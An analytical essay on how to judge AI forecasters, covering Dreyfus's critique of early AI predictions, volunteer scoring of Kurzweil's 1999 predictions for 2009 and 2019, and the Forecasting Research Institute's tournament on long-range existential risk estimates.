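Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired him to evaluate its new AI programme after his brother Stuart, who worked there, put them in touch. In his report, Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had some early success with metals and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

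Dreyfus began with four predictions that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had made in 1957. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. With two years left, Dreyfus reviewed the progress. Simon and his colleagues had written a chess program, and in 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten it in 35 moves. A reviewer had praised another program for finding a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that historians credited it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the field's clearest failure.

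In each area he found the same sequence of early success, bold claims and unexpected difficulty, and he expected the pattern to continue. He was right about Simon's deadline for chess. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after Simon's prediction instead of ten.

Armstrong and colleagues think that readers in 1965 still had good reasons to reject Dreyfus. He was an outsider contradicting the experts, and his claims about the mind rested mostly on his own judgement. Armstrong and colleagues see only weak signs in his favour, such as his knowledge of the field's recent work and his willingness to make claims that could be proved wrong. They conclude that computer scientists should at least have treated his analysis as possible and watched whether the cycle continued.

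This undervalues part of his evidence. Goldman distinguishes statements that outsiders can check from statements that they can't. Nobody needed to understand programming to find out who had beaten the chess program or how old the geometry proof was. When several of a field's public claims fail checks like these, a reader has good reason to doubt the next date it predicts, whoever did the checking.

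Dreyfus's argument for a permanent limit on computers was much harder to check, and experts attacked it. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long reply by the mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968), tried to show that Dreyfus's errors were more than occasional slips. Papert dismissed Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess as a muddle. He also mocked Dreyfus's later argument that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Computer-controlled robots have since played table tennis against people, and chess programs have long been better than any human player. Papert was right about these claims of impossibility, although Dreyfus was the better guide to the next few years.

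### Digital computers after Dreyfus

Dreyfus thought that digital computers could handle only information that someone had made completely explicit. He gave three reasons why the information in everyday life isn't in that form.

Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but endless other facts could matter. The horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that examined every such possibility would never finish, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. To choose which facts to examine, the machine would need a program to decide what was relevant, then another program to guide that one, and so on without end. Words raise a similar problem, because the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings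 are also unsettled. A machine that had to fix every meaning exactly could never fix the first one.

These arguments led him to divide intelligent activity into four kinds and predict how far computers would get with each.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | What he expected of digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word dictionaries, memory games | Success | Programs do this routinely |
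| Simple formal problems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Success | Programs do this routinely |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Little success | Programs beat the best players at chess and go, and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 |
| Informal activity | Translation, riddles, recognising varied patterns, ill-defined problems | None | AI systems translate, answer riddles and describe photographs, though they make mistakes |

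Dreyfus was wrong about the complex formal problems and mostly wrong about informal activity. The circle of word meanings shows why. He said people escape it by leaving meanings partly open, but he didn't foresee that a digital computer could do something similar by calculating with numbers. A modern language model represents each word with a list of numbers and adjusts all the lists together, over many steps, according to the surrounding words. The list for "bank" moves a little towards rivers or towards money at each step, and no word has to be settled before the others.

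Dreyfus's defenders can fairly reply that he was attacking a different kind of program. He quoted Shannon's suggestion that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is quite a good description of a neural network. He also accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but objected that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take impossibly long anyway. He never considered that a much simplified network might be enough. He maintained that machines with the necessary flexibility could not be digital computers, yet today's neural networks run on digital chips.

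His scepticism has held up best on ill-defined problems. METR's tasks are already defined, so even a 12-hour time horizon doesn't show that a system can work out for itself what the problem is. Whether systems can do that is an open question about their capabilities, and it doesn't support his claim of a fixed boundary.

### Was Dreyfus a stopped clock?

In the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong (2013) answered a reader who thought there was nothing to learn from Dreyfus because, like a stopped clock, he always predicted failure. If most bold predictions about AI fail, someone who always predicts failure will have a good record without any insight. A useful forecaster therefore has to be more accurate than that simple rule, just as Tetlock's experts had to beat the rule of always predicting no change.

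Armstrong agreed that Dreyfus wasn't a generally good predictor, but thought that his detailed examples and understanding of the problem were weak signs of quality. A stronger answer would have been that Dreyfus distinguished easy problems from hard ones, which someone who always predicted failure would not have done. Dreyfus expected progress on simple formal problems, and suggested that a chess player who let a machine work through the details would be a formidable opponent. His mistake was to assume that digital computers would never solve problems that were hard in 1965.

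Armstrong and colleagues conclude from the two cases that predictors must be very difficult to assess, because by every reasonable measure the Dartmouth organisers should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, and the opposite happened. But the Dartmouth plan and Dreyfus's paper are among the most famous predictions in AI, and they are interesting partly because the outcome was surprising. A useful indicator of reliability can still be wrong in cases like these.

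Suppose that 50 experts and 50 outsiders each make one long-range prediction, and that 20 of the experts but only five of the outsiders are right. If we pair each expert with each outsider, only the expert is right in 20 × 45 = 900 pairs, and only the outsider is right in 30 × 5 = 150. When exactly one of the two is right, it is therefore the expert in 900 cases out of 1,050, or 86%. A historian could still cite the other 150 cases as evidence against trusting experts. To find out how well a sign such as expertise predicts accuracy, researchers have to score many predictions that they didn't choose for their outcomes.

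### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) comes closer to this, because it makes many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues broke them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who each marked statements, in a random order, as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. One volunteer judged all 172, and the nine made 531 assessments in total.

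| Who scored | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, two reviews | 2009 | 102 of 108 (94%) and 127 of 147 (86%) | | |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

The Youtopia group's result is weaker evidence because nobody randomised the order of the statements or kept the scoring blind. Still, the gap between the two groups' scores shows how much the score depends on who judges the predictions. Both groups' scores differ far more from Kurzweil's assessment than from each other. He commissioned reviews of his own record and added that even the predictions counted as wrong "were not all wrong".

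Some of that gap may come from how people count the statements. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) imagined a group of four statements in which the last three depend on the first. If the first comes true, people would naturally count four successes. If it fails, Kurzweil might count the whole group as one failure. With ten such groups, half of them right, counting every statement gives 20 successes out of 40, or 50%, while counting each failed group once gives 20 out of 25, or 80%. Kurzweil's reviews do have fewer statements than Armstrong's. Readers also suggested that Kurzweil thought some technologies were more widespread than they were, and that the volunteers may not have known about recent products.

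Armstrong and colleagues treated 2009 as a round ten years from publication, not an exact date, so the volunteers' rules counted a prediction as true if it came true by 2011. This gave ten-year forecasts 20% more time. Most of Kurzweil's statements describe technologies that stay in use once they become common, so a later deadline could add successes but would seldom remove any. The two extra years may be fair to Kurzweil, but comparing his score with another forecaster's is fair only if both get the same allowance.

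### What would anyone else have scored?

Nobody knows how 42% compares with chance, because there is no list of equally likely alternatives to the predictions. Armstrong and colleagues call the figure impressive because many of the predictions were specific, and Armstrong also wrote that even 30% was much better than chance. When readers asked for the base rate, the share an ordinary forecaster would get right, Armstrong could offer only a subjective impression.

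The answer could change the verdict completely. One volunteer pointed to a pair of statements about transport. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, which the volunteer marked false, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which the volunteer marked true. That gives 50% on a subject where the only bold claim failed. If 60 of the 172 statements were so safe that 90% came true, and the other 112 were guesses of which 15% came true, the total would be

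(60 × 0.90 + 112 × 0.15) / 172 ≈ 41%

That is almost exactly the volunteers' figure. But if a well-informed person in 1999 would have given most of the statements a 15% chance, 42% would be extraordinary. The predictions also overlap, since steady improvement in chips would make many of them true at once.

A base rate is hard to set now because hindsight makes the successful predictions look obvious. The best evidence would be opinions that people recorded before 2009. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* had read Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out, and remembered noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few dozen copies annotated like that would give a real comparison, though it would still be a little unfair to Kurzweil, since thinking of a prediction is harder than agreeing or disagreeing with one.

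### Ten more years

In 2020, Armstrong scored the book's predictions for 2019, this time with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, with the rest undecided. The share that was at least weakly true was 24%, down from 42% in his earlier assessment.

The scoring rules explain some of the drop. Volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* judged whether each statement was true in 2019, with no two-year leeway. They also had to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success. This rule makes the scoring more consistent but leaves the base rate as uncertain as before. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* lists the average verdict on every statement and how far the volunteers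 disagreed, so a reader can leave out trivial statements and recalculate the score.

Some kinds of prediction did much worse than others. Kurzweil wrongly expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. He also expected chips made from carbon nanotubes, but manufacturers still used silicon. His software predictions did better, including the wide use of neural networks. This difference is a better guide than his overall score to which of his later forecasts to trust.

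After the 2009 results, Armstrong and colleagues advised paying more attention to Kurzweil's model, in which computing improves exponentially, than to his judgement. They thought his inflated view of his own record showed that he made poor use of feedback. The 2019 results support this advice only partly. Computing did keep improving, but that isn't enough to predict whether people will want to wear displays on their eyes. Kurzweil also predicted that most meetings would take place remotely. The technology had made this possible for years, but most people preferred to meet in person until the COVID-19 pandemic changed that within months. Anyone who scored the prediction in 2020 instead of 2019 would have given Kurzweil credit for a change that had nothing to do with his model.

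The 42% that Armstrong published in 2013 for Kurzweil's predictions ten years ahead was a poor guide to his predictions for 2019, which scored far lower. All the predictions came from the same book, so his ability can't have changed between them, but the later ones looked twenty years ahead.

### From two years to 2100

Kurzweil is only one forecaster, and a better test would measure whether people who do well on short-range questions also do well on long-range ones. Tetlock found this link among political experts, but all his long-range questions had to be resolved within the project's two decades. No comparable result exists for forecasts that extend to the end of the century.

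The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to start building a track record for long-range forecasters, who predicted near-term events alongside the chance of disaster by 2100. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. If the forecasters who were accurate about near-term events had clustered at one end of the long-range estimates, readers would have had some reason to favor those estimates.

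The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their beliefs about various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had done well so far were about as likely to be worried as people who had done badly.

The institute measured how short-range accuracy relates to what people believe about 2100, not to whether those beliefs are true, so its results don't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasting. Skill might carry over fully to long-range questions and still not show which forecast to believe, if skilled forecasters disagree with one another.

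The short-range questions were also a poor way to test which side was right. Participants who were most and least worried about AI disagreed strongly about extinction, but their forecasts for 45 shorter-range indicators were surprisingly close. The two sides disagree about what happens later, such as whether people could control a much more capable system.

A score based on 38 questions also contains a lot of luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. If two equally long sets of questions would rank people with a correlation of *r*, and the relationship between true skill and belief is ρ, we should expect to observe about

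ρ × √r

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ρ is 0.3 and *r* is 0.25. The expected correlation is then only 0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction, so a correlation near zero rules out little, and the researchers could easily have missed a modest link.

Beliefs about the risk of extinction may be hard to measure. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds instead of percentages put the risk about a million times lower, equivalent to the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who are more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. If the format of the question can change the answers that much, a correlation with those answers is weaker evidence.

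Another possible sign of a good forecaster is the ability to predict other people's forecasts, which can be measured without waiting for outcomes. The institute asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. People who score well on similar measures have tended to be more accurate on ordinary geopolitical questions. But predicting what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting what will happen, and the measure can't reveal an error that most of the group shares. The institute is still testing whether it works for long-range forecasts.

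Even in 2100, it may be hard to tell who made the better forecast of human extinction by that year. If humanity has died out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it has survived, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance will have given survival 99%, and one who said 6% will have given it 94%. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.94, or about 1.05, which is hardly any reason to prefer one forecaster over the other.

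The institute plans to compare accuracy again in 2030 and 2050, and some of the 2030 questions could be more informative. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (0.99 / 0.91). Neither result would settle the argument about extinction, because a person can expect AGI by 2030 and also expect people to keep it under control.
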